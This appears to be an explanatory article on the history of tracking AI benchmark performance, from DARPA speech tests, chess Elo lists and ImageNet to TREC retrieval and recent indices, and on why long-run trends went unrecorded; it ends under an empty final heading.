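# Tracking AI performance across domains: the history of attempts and why trends were long untracked

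## What tracking AI performance involves

Tracking AI performance means keeping a dated record of how well AI systems do on fixed tests, so that readers can see how scores in a field change over the years and compare changes across fields. Researchers have made many such tests since the 1980s. Ongoing records of the results came later and were patchy, and most of those that span several fields date from 2017 or later.

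A *task* is something people ask an AI system to do, such as transcribe a phone call, play chess or repair a program. A *benchmark* is a fixed test of a task, with set questions or data and a set way of scoring. Its *metric* is the quantity it measures, such as accuracy (the share of right answers) or word error rate (the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken). In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) also require that a community of researchers has adopted the test as a shared way of comparing methods. This condition matters for tracking because a test that only one lab uses can show only that lab's progress.

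A *measurement* is one system's score on one benchmark at one date. The *state of the art* at a given date is the best score published by then, and the *performance trend* is how that best score changes over time. To draw the trend, one sorts the measurements by date and keeps the best score so far at each date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does this for 39 models and 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025, and calls the resulting line the frontier envelope. The line can never get worse because it keeps only the best score so far, so its lack of declines is not a finding about AI. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of systems by their score on a benchmark. It shows which systems currently lead, but not necessarily when they achieved their scores.

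A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the leading systems score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on this. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap between them by the gap that chance could plausibly produce:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

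Here m is the square root of the number of questions, which keeps very large tests from dominating. An index near 1 means the top models are indistinguishable. On a test of 10,000 questions, if the top model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%, the index is about 0.78, which counts as high. If the fifth model scores 84% instead, the index drops to about 0.05.

By this measure, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks show saturation, but that share depends heavily on the damping. If the formula uses the full number of questions instead of its root, the 0.78 falls to practically zero. In the paper's own check, this change left the order of the benchmarks nearly intact (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The index is therefore fairly reliable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are, but much less so for counting how many are saturated. The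 formula also doesn't account for how close scores are to the ceiling, so five models bunched at 30% get a high index too. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation and concede that it is often hard to distinguish from true saturation.

### One result, from the paper to the comparison

Suppose that in May 2025 a university lab publishes a paper on a speech system called Wren. The lab ran Wren on Harbour, a benchmark of recorded phone calls, and reports a word error rate of 6%. (Wren and both benchmarks in this example are invented.)

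That number already depends on many small decisions, such as whether "gonna" counts as an error where the official transcript has "going to", and whether the lab dropped the calls on which its program crashed. The score will also overstate Wren's ability if the recordings were in its training data, a problem known as *contamination*. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, describes similar problems with real scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair jobs on real software, changing only the scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and runs its steps) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 jobs because of trouble with its infrastructure.

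Chance also affects scores. GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test, has 198 multiple-choice questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Published scores still have some value. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA figures with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely, but the exceptions can be large. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while 16 runs by Epoch AI averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to test settings but could not trace it to a specific one, because people who run benchmarks often don't report their prompts and settings.

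Next, someone who keeps a table of speech results enters Wren's result as 6%, Harbour, May 2025, tested by its own makers, along with the scoring rules. There are three possible dates to record, since the lab may have finished the system, run the test and published the paper in different months. Records usually leave out the test conditions. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) built a common format and public store for AI test results and counted what people had recorded. Across 31 reporting formats, every result included the model's name, but on average only 23% included the temperature (a setting for how much randomness goes into the answers) and 27% included the service that ran the model.

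Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another. Batzner and colleagues record both scores, along with the conditions for each. If a table had room for only one, the model's recorded score would differ by about 15 points depending on which software's result was included.

The table should also include the margin of error, which a single dot on a chart doesn't show. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that a 2026 estimate of this for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

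Wren's 6% follows earlier Harbour results of 12% in 2019, 9% in 2021 and 7% in 2023. If another system had already reached 5.5%, Wren's result would still be a measurement, but it would not change the trend.

A trend line is meaningful only if its scores were measured in comparable ways, and often they weren't. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* follows Anthropic's scores on SWE-bench Verified and finds a change of method at nearly every release since Claude 3.7. Anthropic tested that model on 489 of the 500 tasks with three tools. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, removed a tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials. Some of the rise in scores between those models comes from improvement in the models, but the scores alone don't show how much.

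Other series stop because researchers abandon easier datasets for harder ones. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), a report on a 2019 Stanford workshop, lists this among the obstacles to long-run tracking. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) ran into the problem with MMLU, one of the tests on which Indian models do best. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, but that is not evidence that their models are weak.

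Many benchmarks have too few results to show a trend. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language, and only 51% of them had results from three or more dates. Even when there are enough results to plot a curve, a flat one doesn't show whether the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest in the test, or the test leaves no room for higher scores.

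The last step is to compare progress with another field. Suppose Orchard is a benchmark of plant photographs, each with four possible names, on which the best accuracy rose from 60% in 2019 to 90% in 2025, with most of the gain after 2023. Over the same six years, errors on Harbour fell from 12% to 6%. Plant recognition therefore improved five times as much as speech recognition in percentage points (30 against 6). The difference is much smaller when measured by the share of errors eliminated, since plant recognition cut its errors to a quarter and speech recognition cut its errors to a half. Neither measure accounts for the 25% accuracy that random guessing would achieve on Orchard, or for phone calls too noisy for any listener to transcribe.

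Ott and colleagues faced this problem on thousands of benchmarks. They had no trustworthy floors and ceilings for most of them, so they divided each gain by the total gain between a benchmark's first result and its last record. For Harbour, the three gains become 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The shares add up to 1 on every benchmark, so the method shows when each field progressed but not how much.

### Level, single-test trend and overall trend

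A record of AI performance can help answer three questions: how good systems are now (the level), how fast they are improving on one test (the single-test trend), and how fast AI is improving overall (the overall trend). These questions are easy to confuse.

Wren's 6% is a level, so it doesn't show how the error rate got there. It fits the history above, in which each gain was smaller than the one before, but it would fit just as well with a history of 31%, 30%, 29% and then 6%, where little happened for four years until somebody found a better method. Real curves take both shapes. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 of them by form and found that 460 grew fairly steadily, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before rising sharply.

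Knowing the Harbour trend does not reveal the overall trend either. Someone who followed only Harbour would conclude that AI progress was slowing down, while someone who followed only Orchard would conclude that it was speeding up. Tests that are too hard also hide progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that GPT and GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. Even the level of performance depends on the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a clock-reading test got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

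AI models probably have an overall level of performance that can be measured, at least to some extent. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The correlations may overstate the case, because later models tend to beat earlier ones at almost everything, and that alone would raise them. They also reflect only the order of the models, not how fast performance improves. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that getting six answers right instead of four does not make someone 50% better at mathematics, and that equal steps on a combined index are equal only under the assumptions of whoever built it.

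### Who wants the record

Forecasters want the overall trend over as many years as possible so that they can extend it. Ho and colleagues extended theirs by three years, to October 2028, but warned that a naive extension doesn't account for what drives the trend.

Governments want to know the current level and the trend of AI capabilities that pose particular dangers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives both for cybersecurity, where models complete apprentice-level tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), officials will use the findings to inform policy and in their dealings with AI companies and national security partners. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, adds another use, checking what technology leaders claim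 about their own products.

Economists can do little with a benchmark score until someone links it to work that people do. The OECD therefore rates AI on nine scales of human ability, each with five levels. It intends the ratings to show which occupations are more exposed to automation and which skills schools should still teach. A labour economist can make good use of an accurate rating of AI's current abilities without any earlier ratings, while a forecaster would prefer a long series of scores, even from a test that no employer cares about.

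Researchers want to know the best results so far and which areas still lack a good test. Eckersley and Nasser (2017) offered their collection in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* for both purposes. Their employer, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), argued that journalists, policy makers and ordinary users also need to foresee the technology's risks before it arrives.

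### The main attempts, from the 1980s to 2026

According to Raji and colleagues, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began using common datasets and a neutral scorer in the mid-1980s, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA and data from IBM. In the same decade the Swedish Computer Chess Association began rating chess programs, and in 1987 the University of California, Irvine, opened a shared repository of machine-learning data. The US face recognition programme FERET began in 1993, and the ImageNet contest measured image recognition every year from 2010 to 2017. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* compared progress in several fields in 2013. In 2017 Eckersley and Nasser merged it with other collections in EFF's AI Progress Measurement Project, which lasted only that year. The AI Index has tracked the field since 2017, according to Stanford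 HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Ott and colleagues published their map of 3,765 benchmarks in 2022. Time horizons, the OECD's indicators and the ECI were introduced in 2025. By 2026 the ECI drew on 59 benchmarks and scored 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. By May 2026 the repository opened by Batzner and colleagues held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks.

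## Shared tests within single fields, from chess ratings to ImageNet

The first comparable AI scores came from contests and rating lists within single fields. Speech researchers, computer chess hobbyists and image recognition researchers each developed their own way to find out which of their systems was best.

### The common task method

In the 1960s the US government asked John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, to review its spending on machine translation. Pierce concluded that attractive theories of language had distracted people from how badly the systems translated, and funding nearly vanished. DARPA's speech recognition programme also ended in the mid-1970s, and the agency funded no successor for about ten years. Shared tests were not yet part of the field. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation "was not a thing" when Church was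 a graduate student in the late 1970s. Sponsors had to rely mostly on developers' own claims about whether their systems worked.

Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by putting evaluation first. Church and Hestness think that no other kind of programme could have won money in America at the time. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, Wayne had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, create shared speech datasets, and judged the programme by the scores on them. The linguist Mark Liberman later named this way of working the common task method. It goes like this:

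1. The organiser fixes the task and the metric before anyone competes. For speech the metric was word error rate.
2. Every team gets the same training data, with the right answers attached. An early speech collection, TIMIT, had 630 people reading ten sentences each, about five hours of sound in all.
3. The organiser sets aside other examples as a test and keeps the answers secret.
4. Each team builds its system however it likes and runs it on the test. In the strictest version the team hands over its program and a referee runs it. NIST sent out the test recordings and collected the transcripts, so only the answers stayed hidden.
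5. A neutral scorer marks every entry by the same rules and publishes the results together.

The hidden answers stop a team from winning by memorising the test, and the neutral scorer stops it from choosing rules that favour its own system. The scorer also keeps an accurate record. When a bug turned up in one company's entry to the March 2000 telephone speech test, NIST (2000) relabelled the faulty run as a bug, left it in the results, and added the corrected run five days later with a dated note.

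Wayne's method produced graphs that helped sell the research to sponsors. It also changed how researchers worked. *Fairness and machine learning* (2021) reports that those who had objected to two tests a year were soon running their own tests every hour.

### Speech recognition

NIST has run speech tests since 1987. Its own history of them, *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, explains that the results do not form a single line because the programme's managers moved on to harder material whenever error rates had fallen far enough. From about 1992 the teams transcribed newspaper stories read aloud, with no music, background noise or spontaneous talk. In 1995 they tried *Marketplace*, a public radio business programme, and the best system got 27% of the words wrong. NIST then held yearly tests on broadcast news. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus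 and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate was 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998.

An error rate that halves in three years falls by about 21% a year. That fits a pattern Liberman saw across many such contests, in which error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they near a floor set by the task and the quality of the data. The figure is rough, though. The 1995 test used one radio programme and the 1998 test used many radio and television broadcasts, so some of the change may come from the recordings.

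The 1998 results also show what a chart of the lowest error rates would leave out. IBM had the lowest error rate, but NIST's significance tests could not separate its system from those of a French national laboratory and Cambridge University. The best system needed roughly 2,000 hours of computing for each hour of speech in the three-hour test. NIST held a second contest for systems that took less than ten hours per hour of speech, and the best of those had an error rate of 16.1%. That system was about 200 times faster than the leader and nearly matched the previous year's lowest error rate, although on different recordings.

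NIST drew a separate line for the lowest error scores on each kind of speech, and many of those lines are short. A single line joining all the lowest scores would jump upwards each time the tests got harder. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page lists the later tests, which began in 2002 with broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. That series last included broadcasts and phone calls in autumn 2004, and covered only meetings from 2005 to 2009.

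Telephone speech has a longer record because researchers kept using NIST's test from 2000. *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), a post on the blog Language Log, covers Microsoft's announcement that its system had matched professional transcribers, who got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard, a set of recorded calls between strangers. By August 2017 Microsoft had reduced its error rate to 5.1%, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record* (2017). Microsoft measured these later scores itself on a test that was by then 16 or 17 years old, without the fresh recordings and neutral scorer that made the early results trustworthy.

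### Chess

Chess programs need no answer key, because they can play each other. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) did this from 1984 to 2023. Its testers played programs against one another at tournament speed, with two hours for the first 40 moves, and turned the results into Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength in which only the gaps matter. If one player's rating is d points above another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

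$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64%. The Swedish list's top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3573 in 2020, an average of 54 points a year. At that average rate, each year's top program could expect to score about 58% against the previous year's. Chess ratings have no fixed maximum, because a program can always gain points by beating the current best, whereas a speech system cannot get below zero errors.

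The biggest complication with the ratings is hardware, because each rating belongs to a program on a particular machine, and the machines got better. At the end of 2007, the leading program, Rybka, had 2935 points on a 1.2 GHz processor. A year later, a new version of Rybka led with 3238 points on a 2.4 GHz processor with several cores. The yearly table cannot show how much of the 303-point gain came from better programming. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) attributes about half of chess progress to hardware. The ratings also drift as new games are added. The newer version of Rybka stayed on top for two more years on the same kind of machine, and its rating fell by 11 points even though the program had not changed.

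Elo ratings measure only differences between players, so whoever maintains a rating list has to choose its overall level. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page records that the SSDF, a Swedish computer chess association, lowered its ratings by 18 points in 1988, 70 in 1989 and 100 in 2000 to bring them into line with those of human players. A chart that mixed lists from before and after one of these changes would show a false drop in strength.

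For the same reason, ratings from different lists cannot be compared directly. In May 2023, Lc0 became the first program to pass 3600 on the Swedish list, with 3610 points after 297 games (SSDF, 2023). At the end of 2025, the top program on a list kept by another volunteer group, CCRL, had 4090 points (CCRL, 2025). That list is for a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions, and it is based on about 800,000 games among a different pool of 558 programs. The 480-point gap therefore does not measure progress between 2023 and 2025. Linking the lists would require programs that appear in both, playing the same game under similar conditions.

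The Swedish series ended with a list dated 31 December 2023. CCRL was still publishing in September 2026, and it handles the hardware problem better. Banks (2026) explains in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* that CCRL's testers adjust the time limits to the speed of one reference processor, so a program on a faster computer gets less time.

### Image recognition

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes contest (PASCAL VOC) applied the common task method to photographs. European researchers ran it every year from 2005 to 2012, and from 2007 it covered 20 kinds of object, such as cats, sofas and aeroplanes. In the classification task, a system had to decide whether a photograph contained a given kind of object, such as a cat. In the detection task, it also had to draw a box around the object. The metric was average precision, which is higher when the system's most confident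 answers are correct.

In the first years the organisers released a new set of pictures each time, so a higher score could come from a better system or an easier set. From 2009 they kept the old pictures and added new ones, which let people compare results from different years on the pictures those years shared.

The ImageNet contest was far larger, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures in its main task. A system could make five guesses about each test picture and failed if none was right. The winner's error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate of about 16%, while the runner-up had 26%. Nearly every serious entrant then switched to neural networks, and by 2017 the winner's error rate was 2.3%. The organisers used the same data for this task from 2012 on, so the results from those years are unusually easy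 to compare.

The PASCAL VOC contest ended in 2012, too soon to record a large improvement in object detection. Progress on its detection task had slowed by then, and the contest's own results suggested that the field was stuck. But the organisers left their scoring server open, and within two years a neural network called R-CNN had beaten the best earlier score on the 2012 test by more than 30%.

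### Document retrieval, where the gains did not add up

Search engines also had a shared test, which NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) began running in the early 1990s. TREC gave every team the same documents and queries, had people judge which documents were relevant, and published the scores. Researchers could reuse each year's collection indefinitely, which should have made it easy to plot a trend.

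Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, looked for an upward trend in retrieval scores and found little evidence of one. Their workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), describes the method. They went through every paper from the SIGIR conference between 1998 and 2008 and from the CIKM conference between 2004 and 2008, and picked out the 108 that reported scores on TREC collections for ad hoc retrieval, which means answering new queries from a fixed set of documents. For each paper they recorded the baseline (the score of the system the paper started from) and the score after the improvement.

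The main metric was mean average precision. For each query, the evaluator goes down the list of results and, at each relevant document, records the share of documents so far that are relevant. The query's score is the average of those shares, with a zero for every relevant document the system missed. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all queries.

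Scores on a typical collection showed no clear trend over the years. Only three papers reported ad hoc results better than those of the best automatic system in the original contest, and one of those papers was from 1998. Many baselines scored below the contest's median system. Terrier, a free search engine that anyone could have used as a starting point from 2005, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection, and only four results published after its release were higher. Scores did rise steadily on one task, finding the key web pages on a topic, so the method could detect progress.

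How can dozens of papers report significant gains while the best score stays put? Suppose the best system in the original contest scored 0.30. One team takes a plain search engine that scores 0.20, teaches it to treat "run" and "running" as the same word, and reaches 0.22. Another team takes the same engine, adds related words to each query, and gets 0.23. Both teams can truthfully report an improvement, of 10% and 15%, and both improvements can pass a test of statistical significance. But the best score is still 0.30, and the system that achieved it may already have used both tricks. (The numbers are made up.)

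Later experiments confirm that such gains often fail to carry over. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, added the same six techniques to each of 71 entries, both strong and weak, from TREC's web contests of 2009 to 2011. A significant gain on a weak system was a poor predictor of a technique's effect on a strong one, and some techniques made strong systems worse. Testing a technique on several weak systems did not solve this problem.

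The claim that retrieval stood still for a decade needs some qualification. Kharazmi and colleagues noticed that the 2009 charts mixed queries of different lengths. The contest's best scores usually came from systems given a long description of what the searcher wanted, while many later papers used only the short title. When they compared only results from short queries, published results had beaten the contest's record more than once on every collection they replotted, and on two collections most results had. But Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, ran five search systems themselves on nine collections from 1994 to 2005 and again found no overall improvement. The finding about weak baselines holds up better than the finding about stagnation, because retrieval probably did improve, though much less than the number of reported gains would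 suggest.

The data for a trend existed, but hardly anyone compared new scores with old ones. TREC recorded the best score on each collection every year, but few authors or reviewers paid attention to it. They also could not compare the yearly winners directly, because each year brought new queries and scores vary greatly from query to query. Lin (2018) contrasts this with other fields, where each paper copies the leaderboard of earlier results and adds a row. In music retrieval, the organisers of a similar contest did chart the best scores. They found that some tasks had stopped improving, and researchers moved on to other problems.

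Armstrong and colleagues built a public database, evaluatIR.org, where researchers could compare a new result with all the earlier ones. They saw that authors had a reason to avoid it, since few new methods would look competitive there and reviewers might reject the papers. In 2016 Kharazmi and colleagues found that researchers were still testing against weak baselines. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) describes Lin's examples, two recent papers whose neural search methods did no better than a well-tuned non-neural system.

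### Records that could not be compared

Even the good records each covered a single field, in that field's own unit. Between 1995 and 1998, word errors in broadcast transcription fell by half and the top computer rating on the Swedish chess list rose from 2306 to 2460, but word errors cannot be converted into Elo points. Grace's 2013 comparison had to work around this problem, as did later attempts to convert ImageNet scores to other scales.

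The records also depended on each contest's organizers. NIST's Rich Transcription series held its last test in 2009, PASCAL VOC ended in 2012, and ImageNet held its last contest in 2017. Other people could keep using the old test sets, as they did with Switchboard, but no one was responsible for collecting the scores anymore.

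## Why the results were not assembled into trends

By 2015, some people were predicting that machines would rapidly improve themselves, and others were predicting mass unemployment. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, found very little analysis behind such claims about the pace of AI. Analysts of other technologies, such as clean energy, already fitted curves to past progress and extended them, but hardly anyone had tried this for AI as a whole. Two years later, the AI Index still described people debating and making decisions about AI as "flying blind".

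Researchers have offered four kinds of explanation for why trends in AI performance were missing: nobody ran the tests, the scores were scattered across hundreds of papers, the scores could not be fairly compared, or nobody wanted the trends enough to assemble them. Some of these explanations are much better supported than others.

### Tests built to spur progress

Brundage's main complaint was that research on AI evaluation was "static", showing how good a particular system was but not how the field had reached that point or where it might go next. He also observed that researchers mostly designed benchmarks to drive progress in one area, and rarely asked how results in different areas relate or what causes the progress. In the speech contests, for example, moving to harder recordings helped the research but interrupted the series of comparable results.

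A simpler explanation for the 1980s is that many researchers published no scores. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014), a survey of testing methods, cites a count of papers from one conference on AI and law. More than 60% of the 1987 papers contained no evaluation, compared with 20% in 2011.

By then tests were plentiful. Hernández-Orallo's lists, which are only a selection, have 37 entries ranging from theorem proving and poker to pilotless aircraft. He concluded that the problem was now that researchers tested in so many different ways, and no longer a lack of evaluation. In machine learning, they would commonly pick 10 or 20 datasets from the shared repository in Irvine and compare their new method with a few rivals of their own choosing. Two papers that both used the repository might have hardly any datasets in common, so their scores would not form a series. Recommender systems,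 the programs that suggest films or products, have a similar problem today. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) covers 270 datasets and finds that researchers use a few of them repeatedly and many others only sporadically.

Yearly contests could have produced trends with a small change to their rules. In the general game playing contest, which began in 2005, programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without human help. Hernández-Orallo suggested re-entering former contestants each year and calculating Elo ratings to compare one year's field with the next. He also noted that entrants might tune their programs to beat the old, weak ones. Organisers who only need to find this year's winner have little reason to make such a change.

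### One date and several states of the art

Brundage found that most forecasters were trying to predict a single event, the arrival of "human-level AI", and he cites a count of at least nine surveys about the future of AI. People can conduct opinion surveys without a history of scores, so forecasters didn't ask for a better record. The idea of a human level also leaves out much of what matters, because computers already far outperform people at some things, and AI could replace workers in some jobs long before it matches people at everything. The forecasters' focus on one event doesn't explain why researchers in each field failed to keep a record.

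Brundage argues that scores are hard to compare because they depend on the hardware, the amount of training data and how much work experts put into tuning the system. The state of the art in machine vision, for example, could be an algorithm's score on an ordinary home computer or its score on the world's largest computer cluster. DeepMind's DQN learned to play many Atari games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game, and Brundage counts that as more progress than the same scores with hand-tuning. He therefore prefers to speak of several "states of the art" and to list these conditions for each one.

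The 1998 broadcast speech tests had two states of the art, one for the most accurate system and one for a much faster system that made a few more errors. NIST could distinguish them because it ran a separate contest for fast systems. Someone who collects scores from old papers often can't make this distinction, because the papers don't report the test conditions.

Leaderboards add to the problem by ranking systems on a single number. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) describes a task on which a simple model that counts word sequences scores 78%, an older type of neural network scores 81%, and a much larger language model scores 92%. Improving the older network brings no reward unless it changes the ranking. Yet the improved network may be the best system that runs on a cheap machine, and the best performance possible on cheap machines is one of the trends Brundage wanted to follow.

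Comparing different tasks was harder still. According to Hernández-Orallo, machine learning researchers generally believed that nobody should average results from several datasets, because the results have no common unit. If one problem has scores from 0 to 1 and another has scores from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate the average. He thought researchers could solve this at least partly by rescaling the scores or by converting errors into a shared unit, such as their cost in euros. The objection was sound for raw scores, but it also discouraged people from looking for a better scale.

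### Brundage's layered model

Even a complete set of trends for separate fields would not show how hard it is to combine abilities, which Brundage wanted a model of AI progress to include. For example, a customer service job might require someone to understand speech and also recognise what a customer is holding. Having one system that is impressive at language and another that is impressive at vision doesn't mean anyone can build a single system that does both well.

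He borrowed the outline from Hernández-Orallo, who had noticed that the subfields of AI roughly match the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people. The model has three layers. Scores on specific tasks are at the bottom, broader abilities or subfields such as perception and language processing are in the middle, and general intelligence is at the top.

To turn this into a model of progress, one would first track each score over time, or over the effort put into improving it. One would then add the likely causes, such as faster hardware, more training data, and research effort measured in funding or in years of work adjusted for quality. Finally, one would estimate how the abilities affect each other. Improving one ability can strengthen another, as when better machine learning improves language processing, or weaken it, as when a system loses some of one skill to gain another. One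 could then project each ability forward and estimate how soon a single system might combine several of them.

Brundage supplied no equations or numbers. He acknowledged that filling in the model would require new data, and that much of what it needed existed only as verbal description. The model is therefore best read as a list of things to collect. Completing it would take far more than tracking progress requires, because a dated table of scores is useful even if nobody can yet explain what caused them. The integration problem has since become easier to study, because researchers can now test a single language model on language, mathematics and programming and see directly how well it does on all of them.

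### Tasks and abilities

Hernández-Orallo attributes the missing overall trend to researchers testing tasks, such as playing chess, instead of abilities. He defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to do well across a range of information-processing tasks. Researchers can observe performance on a task directly, but they have to define an ability and then infer it from several kinds of evidence. Spatial ability, for example, is necessary for driving a car but not sufficient, so a driving test alone can't measure it.

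AI's progress looks impressive when judged by tasks. Hernández-Orallo reckoned that machines surpassed people at calculation in the nineteenth century, at chess in the 1990s, and at Texas hold 'em poker in the 2010s. But he thought nobody could say how much progress there had been in abilities rather than tasks. Some people argued that machines had become more intelligent over the previous fifty years, and others that only computing power had grown. None of the task tests he surveyed could settle this disagreement.

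Giving computers human intelligence tests would not have given a reliable measure of progress either. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. The program identified the type of each question and applied a method they had written for that type. They said it was not intelligent. A rising trend in computer IQ scores might therefore have reflected only how well programmers knew the tests.

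Hardly anyone had measured general abilities in machines, so the data for an overall trend did not exist. There was little reason to measure them, because most systems could do only one thing. But anyone could have kept a record of chess ratings or speech recognition errors without a theory of intelligence, so the lack of general measurements does not explain why trends in single domains went untracked.

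The distinction is still in use. *Just aware enough* (2026), which is about testing artificial systems for awareness, repeats Hernández-Orallo's view that task tests suit specialised systems and ability tests suit general ones. Hernández-Orallo went on to propose a list of 14 abilities for describing AI systems, which he wrote up for the OECD in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*.

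### What earned researchers credit

The most common explanation is incentives. Researchers can publish a paper about beating the best score, but usually not about keeping a careful table of old scores. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how the field uses datasets, reports that the field has been widely criticised for focusing almost exclusively on improving benchmark scores. *Position* (2024), a paper in favour of publishing negative results, argues that machine learning would benefit immensely if people re-implemented existing methods, tested them and published the results. That would also produce better trends, because old and new methods would be compared on the same test under the same conditions.

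*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that people rewarded for the easily measured parts of their job neglect the other parts. A record score is very easy to measure, but the value of a well-kept archive is much harder to judge and may not be clear until years later.

Researchers also face pressure from outside the field. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) points out that newspapers tend to sensationalise hints of human-level performance, and that investors sometimes fund a startup on the basis of a single paper. Neither group gains much from a table showing that a year's improvement was about average.

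Most of this is argument, with little direct evidence. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with computer scientists about how they use leaderboards. All three language-processing researchers said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing models. Researchers in human-computer interaction felt no such pressure, and neither did those in systems and privacy, where reviewers care more about theoretical guarantees. The interviews included too few people to show how common the pressure is, but they suggest that it varies a lot between fields.

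The pressure to compare a new method with the best existing one can also help the record, because authors must find the best score and publish it next to their own. A table of results then grows without anyone being in charge of it. Without this comparison, authors can claim improvements over weak baselines, as the 2009 retrieval study found in a decade of papers. But the pressure lasts only as long as people care about the benchmark. Once they move to a harder one, nobody earns credit for updating the old table or working out how the two benchmarks relate.

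Long records of AI performance depend heavily on someone wanting them for their own sake. In chess, for example, Swedish hobbyists rated programs for almost forty years and produced one of the longest series in AI.

### What people found once they looked

The scores existed and survived, since several people were able to assemble them later. As early as 1995, the first edition of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook plotted thirty years of ratings for the best chess programs, starting in 1965. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), Russell and Norvig extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997.

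Larger collections followed, from Grace in 2013 and from Eckersley and Nasser in 2017. Even Ott and colleagues' map of thousands of vision and language benchmarks has only five authors, so the work did not require a large team. Storage was not the obstacle either, because researchers could already share data, software and results on the website OpenML when Hernández-Orallo wrote his survey.

These efforts are strong evidence that the data existed, at least from the 1990s on and for popular tasks. The scores were scattered, but small teams could gather them when they tried. For a long time, too few people seem to have wanted the result badly enough to do the work.

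Success in compiling results for vision and language doesn't show that a record for robotics would have been as easy to make, because people who compile results naturally start with fields that have popular benchmarks and clearly reported scores. Many benchmarks also have too few results to show a trend. A small team can gather scattered results years later, but it can't recover test conditions that nobody wrote down, so comparability depends largely on what people recorded at the time.

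### How later reviews judged the gap

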